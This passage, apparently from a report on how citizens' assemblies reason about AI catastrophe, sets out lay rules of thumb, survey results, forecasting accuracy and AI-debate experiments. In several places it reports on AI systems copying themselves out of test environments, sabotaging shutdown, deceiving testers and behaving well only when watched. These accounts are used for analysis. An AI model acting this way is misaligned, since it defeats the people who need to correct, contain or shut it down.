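A high correlation is necessary but not sufficient, because both halves may leave out permanent damage, the feature that makes AI catastrophe different. If every question comes from an incident whose damage people could repair, someone who relies on repairing things afterwards will do well on both halves. The test should therefore include some cases from outside AI in which the damage was permanent and the outcome is known, such as the release of cane toads in Australia in 1935 to control beetles in sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, and nobody has been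 able to remove the toads.

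## The rules of thumb people use about AI danger, and where each gets stuck

When an interviewer asks about AI danger, many people give a short argument, such as "it can always be switched off", and stop there. A rule of thumb like this works as a search rule, because people use it to decide which proposals to keep and which to replace.

Surveys mostly record beliefs, so working out how a person would move from one policy to another takes some guesswork. Agreement with a survey statement can also mean very little. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports that 61% of respondents thought AI would likely never surpass human intelligence, while 63% thought it would likely become so intellectually advanced that humans couldn't control it. At least 24% must have said both. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, but few people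 can be reasoning carefully from both.

We can test whether a rule has a lower limit by adding a terrible proposal to the list of answers. Someone who replaces every proposal with a pause still ends on a pause, so their worst result doesn't change. But if someone thinks any policy will do, they keep the terrible proposal, so their worst result becomes as bad as that proposal, and their rule has no lower limit.

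The scores below continue the invented example of an AI system that has tried to copy itself out of a test environment. Releasing it as planned scores 0, an unenforced ban scores 20, the current policy of a safety report by the company itself scores 30, and outside inspectors who can block release score 80.

### "It can be switched off"

The best evidence on why people dismiss the danger is a 2023 study from Rethink Priorities. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* asked Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, then sorted the reasons given by the 31.2% who disagreed. Of those who disagreed, 8.8% said that AI would remain under human control, and one didn't see why a dangerous computer "cannot just be shut off". This group makes up only about 3% of the whole sample, which understates how common the belief is because respondents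 wrote down only the reasons that occurred to them.

More recent surveys approach the belief indirectly. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) quizzed 2,000 US adults in September and October 2025 about what AI can already do. Just under half correctly said that it can deceive humans, and fewer correctly said that it can act to prevent its own shutdown. Those who missed the shutdown question didn't necessarily think that an off switch would always work, since they could also answer "not sure" or say that AI would gain the ability later.

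Some experts hold the belief too. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, mostly academics, and 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a much larger figure. In its June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely US voters from online opt-in panels, 86% thought the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Someone who uses that demand as a search rule rejects every proposal that doesn't provide a switch. By contrast, believing that a switch already exists lets a person accept any proposal, including releasing the system as planned, so their floor is 0, meaning that there is no limit on how bad an accepted proposal can be.

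The belief that people can switch off a dangerous AI is reasonable for a chatbot that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can cut off access. It is a poor guide if the system has copied itself elsewhere, or if hospitals depend on it so heavily that nobody dares to turn it off. Someone who holds this belief would benefit most from knowing who would notice the problem, who could shut the system down, and whether the switch has worked on a system that resisted. The AI Policy Institute cites controlled tests in which frontier models sabotaged shutdown instructions.

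Field's results suggest that knowledge may help. Among experts who knew a fair amount about scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought AI could always be turned off, compared with 41% of the other experts. But the better-informed group had only about 25 people, and people who already worry about AI may be more likely to read about how to supervise it.

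### "Nothing terrible has happened yet"

Some people conclude that present policy is good enough because AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. Among the Americans who disagreed with the extinction statement, 21.6% told Rethink Priorities that AI was not yet a threat. People often seem to judge the danger from everyday experience. One respondent couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably and inferred that dangerous AI was a long way off. In Field's survey, 42% of experts agreed that AI better at science than the best human scientists was "too far away to be worth worrying about".

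People can also believe in the danger without treating it as urgent. In a poll by the online magazine The Argument, a quarter of voters thought AI could drive humanity extinct but didn't rank AI among their top two issues. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives. Ranking other issues above AI may also be sensible for someone who can't pay the rent.

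One psychological explanation for waiting is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) lists it among the barriers to engaging with extinction risk, along with avoiding thoughts about death. According to the AI Policy Institute, the length of task that AI can complete on its own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Suppose it has just risen from one hour to two. Someone who expects another hour every seven months will predict seven hours in about three years, but continued doubling would give 64 hours.

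The rule has been right every year so far. One of Rethink Priorities' respondents had written a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that 39 years had passed. Halting AI research in 1984 would have sacrificed a great deal and prevented no catastrophe.

However, 39 years without a catastrophe are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If the chance of catastrophe had been 2% every year, the chance of avoiding one for all 39 years would still have been 0.98³⁹, or about 45%. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it assumes the computers of 1984 were as dangerous as today's.

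The rule keeps whatever policy is in place until disaster strikes, however bad that policy is. A near miss might lead people to abandon the rule sooner. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups held in July and August 2026. In the first round, the messages relied on warnings from AI company leaders and failed to make catastrophe plausible to conservatives. In the second round, the messages described the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

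This evidence is suggestive but weak. Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or the size of the effect, and it changed other parts of the message between rounds. A near miss can also reassure people, since someone can point out that nobody died.

### "A machine has no motives"

Of the Americans who rejected the extinction statement, 5% told Rethink Priorities that AI could not cause harm, usually because it lacked consciousness, emotions or autonomy. So there is little evidence that ordinary people commonly use this rule. It is better documented among experts. In Field's sample, 37% agreed that future AI systems would be "tools without their own goals or drives".

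Experts who agreed with this also tended to think that AI could be turned off and that people overstate catastrophic risks. If lay people's beliefs cluster in the same way, members of an assembly could use several of these rules and still have little useful diversity. A member who thinks AI can be turned off and one who sees it as only a tool would both keep the same bad proposal, for different reasons.

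Some people make the opposite mistake. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps disputes about AI risk, includes the argument that a century of fiction has taught people to expect a robot takeover and to overestimate how intelligent robots are. When Engagious described the Hugging Face incident, participants brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but the script had mentioned Hollywood, which may have prompted them.

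Treating AI as a tool works well when a bank's software wrongly rejects a loan. The customer needs somebody to find the error and has no reason to ask about the software's motives. The rule works poorly for a system that pursues a goal over many steps. Such a system might resist shutdown because it can't finish its task once it is off, just as a chess program protects its king without fearing death. Systems with very different goals may adopt the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, which experts call instrumental convergence.

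A catastrophe also doesn't require a machine with motives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists people using AI to design biological weapons as one path to disaster. Someone who relies on this rule might therefore decide to punish users who break the law and leave developers alone. When the AI Policy Institute offered voters a "no regulation" option of this kind, only 8% preferred it to mandatory safety standards.

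In the example, people who use this rule keep even the proposal to release the system as planned, because they think a tool can't have meant to escape. Evidence of what the system did when somebody tried to stop it is more likely to change their minds than a debate about whether it is conscious.

### Trusting or distrusting the people who build it

People who can't check a safety claim often judge the person making it. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. According to Axios, many people took Hubinger's post for either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing shortly before the company's stock market launch. So the same warning can alarm one listener and make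 another more suspicious. In Engagious' first round, liberals found warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

Most Americans don't seem to trust AI companies to supervise themselves. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. In Bryson Gillette's survey, one in five adults trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety.

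People who knew the least trusted the companies most. When asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, the 15% with the lowest quiz scores ranked technology companies first, while the highest scorers ranked international scientific organisations first. Frequent users and people who called themselves experts often resembled the low scorers, so an organiser shouldn't assume that people familiar with AI understand its dangers.

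A person who trusts a company settles on whatever the company recommends. They end at 30 if it recommends its own safety report and at 0 if it recommends releasing the system as planned.

Distrust is useful when a company says that nobody else needs to check its work. But someone who opposes whatever companies support will sometimes replace a good answer with a worse one. When Amodei promised outside evaluators employee-like access, anyone following this rule would have had a reason to reject outside evaluation. In the example, they could move from inspectors, worth 80, to a ban that nobody enforces, worth 20. Both trust and distrust can break the never-worse rule, and neither by itself limits how bad the answer can be.

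To improve on either rule, people need to know what the speaker gains from being believed and whether anyone without a stake in the claim has checked it. An expert's employer may also matter. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025) found that 60% of AI experts at colleges and universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The company experts may be biased, but they may also know more about what the companies do.

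### "Today's harms show tomorrow's"

Most Americans who worry about AI give reasons drawn from everyday life. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, and 57% rated AI's risks to society as high. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* groups the main reasons these respondents gave.

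| Main reason for rating the risks as high | Share |
| --- | --- |
| AI weakens human skills and connections | 27% |
| AI makes accurate information harder to find or recognise | 18% |
| People may not be able to control AI | 17% |
| People may use AI for crime or other harmful purposes | 11% |

Only about one adult in ten both rated the risks as high and gave control as the main reason. Some of them may have meant slow regulation more than an AI system escaping human control. Only 6% rated the risks as low, too few for Pew to analyse their reasons. Those reasons would have been especially useful here, since they are the rules of thumb that lead people to do nothing.

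Other studies find a similar pattern. Travis M., in *What's scaring people about AI?*, compared 16 concerns and found that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a randomised trial by the Social Change Lab in which 3,467 British adults read about various AI harms, and human extinction did least to make them willing to act. These message tests measure what motivates people, not what they consider likely, and someone convinced of a danger may still have no idea what to do about it.

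AI researchers often think about everyday harms too. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* analysed concerns that nearly 4,000 researchers described in their own words, and most were preoccupied with tangible problems in how people use AI.

The rule works well only when large and small harms have the same cause. If a system lies to testers about a trivial task, it makes sense to worry about what it would do when more is at stake. But a system copying itself would be a different kind of harm from job losses, and retraining programmes that might help people who lose their jobs to AI would do nothing to stop it.

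In the example, this rule might lead people to make the company close the gap through which the system tried to escape, and then allow the release. Suppose this answer is worth 40. It is mediocre because the system may find another gap, but the floor stays at 40 when somebody proposes something worse. Asking what the same failure would look like in a more capable system, and whether anyone could undo the damage, could help people move past this answer. But if there is no visible harm to respond to, the rule turns into "nothing terrible has happened yet" and loses its floor.

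### "If in doubt, stop"

Many people support a halt when asked about it on its own. In a Bryson Gillette survey, reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, just under two thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. But nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least a third of respondents must have supported both. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so the survey's wording deserves a close look.

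The AI Policy Institute's survey is more revealing because it offered people alternatives. One was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Another was mandatory standards, including safeguards against bioweapons and loss of human control.

| Choice offered | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Ban or no regulation | Ban, 63% to 17% |
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | Standards, 78% to 8% |
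| Mandatory standards or ban | Standards, 66% to 21% |

These results come closer than any others in the surveys to showing people searching. A majority would move from no regulation to a ban, and from a ban to mandatory standards. Most voters treat a ban as a fallback they will give up for something that seems better, and only about a fifth still choose it when standards are available.

Support for banning local data centres also fell, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative changed from a data centre with no AI-specific rules to one with safeguards.

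A halt makes sense when waiting does little harm and the possible damage is permanent. Axios compares the experts' warnings to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Few people would want Boeing to keep building it. A halt makes less sense if it cuts off a system patients depend on, or if one country stops while a more reckless one continues. Some conservative men in Engagious' groups worried that nothing would make China restrain itself, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement. This suggests that people's answers could change if they knew whether others would stop and who would check.

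Suppose an enforceable halt is worth 50 in the example. Someone who always insists on it has a floor of 50, but they break the never-worse rule whenever they reject the inspector option, which is worth 80. If they can't tell an enforceable halt from a ban that nobody enforces, their floor is only 20, the value of that ban.

Someone who uses a halt only as a fallback does better. They choose a halt over no regulation but accept good standards when somebody proposes them, so they never make an answer worse, and the worst answer they settle on is still decent. The majority's choices fit this pattern, which is the most encouraging evidence here about ordinary citizens. But the survey described the standards by their intended results, so it does not show whether voters would notice that a real set of standards had no means of enforcement.

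### The floors compared

| Rule of thumb | What it does with a proposal | Floor in the invented example | Does a worse proposal lower the floor? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "It can be switched off" | Keeps it | 0 | Yes |
| "Nothing terrible has happened yet" | Keeps it | 0 | Yes |
| "A machine has no motives" | Keeps it | 0 | Yes |
| Trust the company | Adopts the company's view | 0, if the company wants to release the system | Yes, if the company supports it |
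| Distrust the company | Rejects what the company supports | 20, if the company supports inspectors and opposes a ban | Yes, if the company opposes it |
| "Today's harms show tomorrow's" | Replaces it with a remedy for the latest harm | 40 | No, if there is a visible harm |
| "If in doubt, stop" | Replaces it with a halt | 50, or 20 if an unenforced ban counts as a halt | No |

If c is the value of existing policy, which is 30 in this example, only "today's harms" and an enforceable halt pass. The table treats each rule as if a person followed it without exception, but people combine rules, so someone who thinks AI can be switched off may still want inspections.

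People who keep every proposal mostly slow a relay search, although a majority of them could block every improvement in a vote. Distrustful people can undo a good answer during the search, even though distrust has a higher floor in the table.

### Where the public and AI experts disagree

These floors don't depend on whether a rule's users agree with experts. McClain and colleagues asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions in 2024 and found large differences between the two groups.

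| | US adults | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| Are more excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| Expect AI to reduce the number of jobs | 64% | 39% |
| Expect AI to reduce the number of truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| Are highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
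| Worry more that regulation will be too weak than too strict | About 60% | 56% |

Some of these differences could exist without anyone being mistaken. AI may well benefit the people who build it more than it benefits cashiers, so both groups could be right about their own prospects. Whether someone is more excited than concerned depends partly on their values. The number of truck drivers in 20 years is a factual matter, but nobody can check it yet.

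The experts also disagreed with one another, with 63% of the men but only 36% of the women expecting AI to have a positive effect on the country. They were authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, and the results represent only those who answered. Having published on AI doesn't make someone an expert on catastrophe. In Field's sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it.

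Expert estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from almost zero to 99%, according to Field, so an organiser who marked lay people wrong for disagreeing with experts would first have to choose which experts to use. The public's mood is no better as a standard. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* found that in June 2026, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, but people can be concerned for bad reasons.

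Field randomly assigned experts to read one of four short texts, three about the dangers of advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Their opinions changed little, and Field found no clear effect of any text. Only 87 people remained by the last part of the survey, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, there is little reason to expect one handout to make an assembly's members give up a rule they have relied on for years.

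### Whether simple rules work without feedback

A long line of research supports rules of thumb. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues study "fast and frugal" heuristics, which ignore most of the available information. People can use one of them, take-the-best, to guess which of two cities is larger. They start with the most reliable cue, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. If only one city has such a team, they pick it and ignore everything else. Across 20 sets of real data, take-the-best was right about 71% of the time on new cases, compared with 68% for multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the cues together. Regression had adapted too closely to accidents in the data it learned from.

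Shortcuts can also help voters. In 1988, Californians voted on five competing proposals to reform car insurance. The political scientist Arthur Lupia found that voters who knew little about the proposals, but knew which ones the insurance industry supported, voted much like the best-informed voters. This finding is the strongest support for judging AI policies by who backs them. But the shortcut worked because the insurers' interests were fairly clear. A warning from an AI company is much harder to interpret, because it might reflect honest fear, a wish to impress investors, or a hope that new rules will burden smaller rivals.

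Take-the-best also has to learn which cues are reliable. The reliability of a cue is:

v = R / (R + W)

Here R is the number of past comparisons in which the cue pointed to the right answer, and W the number in which it pointed to the wrong one. For AI catastrophe, both are zero, so v is undefined. We have no record of past catastrophes to use in checking whether a company's warning is a better cue than a quiet safety record.

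Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein studied the skilled intuitions of firefighters. In a joint 2009 article, they agreed that people can trust intuition only if their surroundings are regular enough to be predictable and they have had a chance to learn those regularities. Firefighters get this chance because they see many fires and soon find out whether they were right, but nobody has had comparable practice with AI catastrophe.

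Gigerenzer's side can reasonably reply that experts and complicated models have no record of AI catastrophes to learn from either, and that a model with many parts has more ways to go wrong. The lack of feedback is therefore a reason to distrust everyone's confidence, and it doesn't favor complicated reasoning over simple rules.

But some simple rules are riskier than others. Even without knowing how often a rule will be right, an organiser can ask what happens when it is wrong. If people rely on "it can be switched off" and it is wrong, they may leave a dangerous system running with no safeguards. If they follow "if in doubt, stop" when they should have continued, and the halt is enforceable and temporary, society loses some years of AI's benefits. That loss could be serious, for example if a delayed medicine would have saved many lives, but people could still change the policy afterwards.

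People do get feedback on parts of the problem. Testers can run a controlled trial to find out whether a system resists shutdown, and inspectors can hide a fault to see whether a company's checks find it. An assembly member who says that AI can always be switched off could watch a shutdown trial and see whether the switch worked. Success would not guarantee that the switch would work on a more capable system, but failure would give the member a reason to reconsider.

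## How lay people perform when their answers can be checked

People can check the result of a shutdown trial, but no question about AI catastrophe has a checkable result yet. The closest evidence about lay people's ability comes from studies that asked members of the public to forecast AI progress, predict what an AI system will do, or choose between two answers after hearing a debate. Most people ended the debates with the better answer, though sometimes only by a narrow majority, and those who began with the wrong answer kept it more often than they gave it up.

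### Forecasts of AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public alongside its 2022 tournament for experts and superforecasters. Williams, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, describes the respondents as college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, who answered a subset of the questions. The institute found that they scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant on the resolved questions, so a typical graduate would have ranked about 97th in a field of 100 participants. The most and least accurate groups within the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart.

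This result shows that the graduates did worse on average than the participants, but not how far they were from the truth. If the participants' scores were bunched together, a small difference in accuracy would look large when measured in standard deviations.

The participants predicted AI progress poorly. The table shows the probabilities they gave in 2022 to results that AI systems later achieved.

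| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters expected less progress than the experts did, which made their forecasts about green technology more accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Expecting technology to improve slowly therefore worked fairly well for hydrogen and badly for AI, and nobody could have known in 2022 which subject it would suit.

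The public seems to rely on this rule even more than the experts do. *Introducing LEAP* presents forecasts by more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, most of whom were especially engaged participants in earlier research. The organisers reweighted the public's answers to represent the US population. The public's median forecast implied less AI progress than the experts' in 71% of the comparisons and more in 21%. For example, the public expected driverless cars to provide 12% of US rideshare trips by the end of 2030, while the experts expected 20%. 6% of the public, compared with 23% of the experts, thought AI would by then master FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

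Most of these forecasts are about 2030 or 2040, so it is too early to score them. But both the experts and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress. If this panel's experts have also underestimated it, the public's forecasts are probably worse than theirs.

The experts also disagreed with each other more than the typical expert disagreed with the typical member of the public. Asked what share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered by AI, the median expert said 25% and the median member of the public 15%. But the lowest quarter of experts said 10% or less and the highest quarter said 50% or more, so the public's median answer would not have stood out among the experts' answers.

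(News of the panel often included a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. That figure is not a probability. The organisers had asked experts what share of the panel would later choose the rapid scenario as the best description of the world, and they corrected their wording after readers pointed this out.)

The Forecasting Research Institute continues to survey all three groups. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers questions about when AI will match human abilities in general and about near-term scores on a test of how long a task AI can complete. The near-term questions will be the better test of lay people because the answers can be checked sooner.

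### Traces of the worst forecasts

None of these comparisons includes the worst individual forecasts, which are what the floor depends on. Some indirect evidence comes from *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which uses questions from ForecastBench, a continuing test of predictions about world events in general. The measure of error, known as the Brier score, is:

error = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

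| | Forecasts per question | Error of the median forecast | Error of the mean forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | About 8 | 0.1110 | 0.1123 |
| Public | About 49 | 0.1450 | 0.1586 |

As a group, the public does much better than someone who always says 50%. But using the mean instead of the median to combine forecasts adds 0.0136 to the public's error and only 0.0013 to the superforecasters'. Since extreme forecasts affect the mean more than the median, the larger increase for the public suggests that some people gave badly wrong answers. It doesn't show how wrong they were, or whether the same people were wrong each time.

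Large crowds can still be reliable. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the crowds predicted, but the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. People choose to join such platforms, so they are not a random sample of citizens, and a well-calibrated crowd can include some terrible forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the median public forecast fell from second place on ForecastBench to 22nd within a year, as language models overtook it.

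The public's estimates of catastrophic risk depend heavily on how the question is phrased. In the tournament's research, the median public estimate of existential risk was 5% with one phrasing and about one in 15 million with another. No outcome can show which estimate is closer to the truth, but the choice of phrasing would determine whether an organiser concluded that the public was alarmed or saw almost no danger.

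### Predicting what an AI system will do

Members of an assembly might watch an AI system pass some tests and then have to guess how it would behave elsewhere. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied such guesses in 2024. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants saw an agent's performance on one task and predicted its performance on another. They predicted well when the agent was human and poorly when it was a language model. In the same year, Dreyfuss and Raux found a likely reason, that people expect the same things to be hard for AI as for humans.

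It is sensible to assume that a person who succeeds at a hard task can also do easier ones. Someone who can do calculus, for example, can almost certainly do long division. An AI system's abilities are less even, so its success on a hard task is weaker evidence that it will succeed on an easy one.

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* extends this research from factual questions to predictions of choices. In a laboratory experiment, people predicted other humans' choices much more accurately than an AI's, and they expected the AI to choose as they would. A juror who reasons like this would ask what they would do if someone tried to switch them off, and the answer may have little to do with the system being judged.

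The errors also tend to go in one direction. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) summarises evidence that people who have used language models overestimate how well the models will perform in future, particularly with larger models and high stakes. So people seem to expect too little of AI in general over the coming years and too much of the system in front of them. When the subject is catastrophe, these errors don't cancel out, because both give people a reason to leave things as they are. The first leads them to think that dangerous systems are a long way off, and the second leads them to trust a system because it has worked well so far.

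This research bears on whether people judge correctly more than half the time, and especially on whether they recognise dangerous systems. But the participants predicted test answers and everyday choices, and a study of danger would have to include systems that behave well in front of testers and badly elsewhere. Professional training may not be enough to prevent misjudgments either. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* cites an experiment in which management consultants could do worse with GPT-4 than without it when a task was beyond the model's abilities.

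### Choosing between two answers

Experiments on AI debate are the closest available test of whether lay people recognise a better answer. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides between them. AI safety researchers study this method because people may one day have to supervise systems that know more than they do.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people recruited online to choose between true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. About half the participants held a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Everyone chose a statement, read the arguments and chose again. Some participants read a debate between two copies of Claude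 Opus 4.5, each of which had three turns of up to 100 words. A comparison group questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

The published percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

| | One adviser | Two debaters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 80 | 92 |
| Right at the start | 41 | 38 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 18 | 4 |
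| Changed from wrong to right | 16 | 19 |
| Right at the end | 39 | 53 |

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement, while the single adviser made no significant difference. It is less certain that people like these would be right more than half the time after debate, because 92 people tossing coins would have about a 9% chance of getting at least 53 correct answers.

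People who switched from a right answer to a wrong one broke the never-worse rule. With one adviser, 18 of the 41 people who started with the right answer (44%) gave it up. After a debate, only 4 of 38 (11%) did. The same kind of person can therefore break the rule often or rarely, depending on whether someone presents the other side.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a similar pattern on a subject people already had strong opinions about. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged factual claims that experts had checked against journal articles. The judges could question the AI systems, which could cite sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 sessions with a single adviser.

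Both experiments also show how rarely debate corrected people who were wrong. The figures for Rahman and colleagues are calculated from their published percentages.

| After a debate | Carro and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers that people kept | 89% | 85% |
| Wrong answers that people corrected | 35% | 45% |

Lay judges in these experiments were better at keeping a right answer than at abandoning a wrong one. Suppose an assembly of 101 members adopts changes by majority vote. All of them believe in the current proposal, hear a debate about an alternative, and then vote independently, keeping right answers and abandoning wrong ones at the rates Carro and colleagues found. If the current proposal is better, it will almost certainly survive. If the alternative is better, the assembly will adopt it only about 0.1% of the time, or about 16% of the time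 at the rates from the COVID-19 experiment.

So a majority rule could protect good policies from a persuasive speaker, but it could also make bad ones very hard to replace. These estimates are rough because only 54 people in the first experiment started a debate with the wrong answer, and the true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 49%. A belief someone already holds may also be harder to change than their view of a draft policy they heard about that morning. In a real assembly, some members would prefer the alternative from the start.

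People's prior beliefs made a large difference. Among participants with a false general belief, debate raised accuracy from 20% to 44%. In none of the set-ups that Carro and colleagues tried did this group end up right more than 48% of the time. An assembly drawn mostly from people with the same misconception could therefore get less accurate as it grew, even after a fair debate. (The differences within each belief group were not statistically significant on their own.)

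### When one trusted adviser is better than a debate

A single adviser sometimes helps judges more than a debate does. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, when the adviser argued for the truth, judges who had been wrong changed their minds 75% of the time, much more often than after a debate. But the adviser also talked judges out of a correct answer about half the time when arguing for a falsehood.

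Overall, judges ended up right in 84% of sessions with a truthful adviser and 37% of sessions with a mistaken one. If an adviser is right with probability q, the judges' expected accuracy is:

0.84q + 0.37(1 − q)

When q is above about 0.7, this exceeds the 70.1% that judges achieved after debates. On these figures, an assembly would be better off listening to one expert who is right nine times out of ten than hearing both sides argued equally well. But the assembly would have to know that the expert was that reliable, and nobody has a track record like that on AI catastrophe. If the expert is wrong about the one system that matters, most members will probably be wrong too.

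Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied advice that is usually good. In one experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of them right. The participants knew that it was usually, but not always, correct. Someone who accepted every answer would score 75%. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This didn't improve their accuracy overall, but it did help when the model was wrong.

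Those cases may matter most for an assembly on AI catastrophe. If a company's safety assessments are usually right, hearing the opposing argument could show little benefit in the overall results and still be worthwhile for the occasional bad assessment.

Having participants do more research themselves did not reliably help. In a second experiment, people checked GPT-4's answers online, some with guidance on how to do so and some without. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Carro and colleagues found that people with a single adviser also became more confident, from an average of 57 to 73 out of 100, although their accuracy didn't improve.

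Confidence predicted accuracy better after a debate. In the debate and group-discussion samples combined, 61% of all judgments made after reading a debate were right, compared with 75% of those made with confidence of at least 85. An organiser could give more weight to confident answers, but only about a quarter of the judgments were that confident, and a quarter of those were wrong.

Neither debate experiment gave human experts the same task, so it isn't known how much better specialists would have done. Both experiments also tested AI judges. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for humans. In Carro and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time before it read the debate and 79% afterwards, though the drop could be due to chance. Many of the facts were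 probably in the model's training data, so its higher score doesn't show that it was better at weighing arguments.

### Groups whose members differ in ability

The best-known experiment on unequal partners is *Optimally Interacting Minds*, which Bahador Bahrami and colleagues published in 2010. Two people saw the same pair of brief displays and had to say which one contained a higher-contrast patch. Each decided alone, and if they disagreed, they talked it over and gave a joint answer. Pairs of similar ability did better than their better member alone, even when nobody told them whether their answers had been right, but pairs of very different ability did worse than that member alone.

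Bahrami and colleagues explain this with a model in which people share how confident they are and give each other's confidence equal weight. If s₁ and s₂ measure how sensitive the two people are to the difference in contrast, the pair's sensitivity is:

s(pair) = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

Combining the two judgments adds up their useful information but also combines their random errors, so the sum is divided by √2. The pair outperforms its stronger member only if the weaker member is at least about 41% (√2 − 1) as sensitive.

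Suppose the stronger member is right 84% of the time on displays of a given difficulty.

| Weaker member is right | Pair is right |
| --- | --- |
| 79% | 90% |
| 66% | 84% |
| 62% | 82% |
| 54% | 78% |

Being right more than half the time is therefore not enough to make someone helpful in a pair. A partner who is right 62% of the time would help in a large independent vote, but lowers the pair's accuracy here because the pair treats unequal judgments as equal. The weaker partner's judgment still contains information, and if the pair gave it the right weight, even someone who was right 54% of the time would do no harm.

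In *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures* (2015), Ali Mahmoodi and colleagues ran similar experiments in Denmark, Iran and China. Participants gave each other's opinions nearly equal weight however much their competence differed, even when they received explicit feedback about the difference or could earn money by being more accurate. Members of a citizens' assembly on AI would not get such feedback about catastrophe, and the custom of giving every member an equal say would also push them towards weighting opinions equally.

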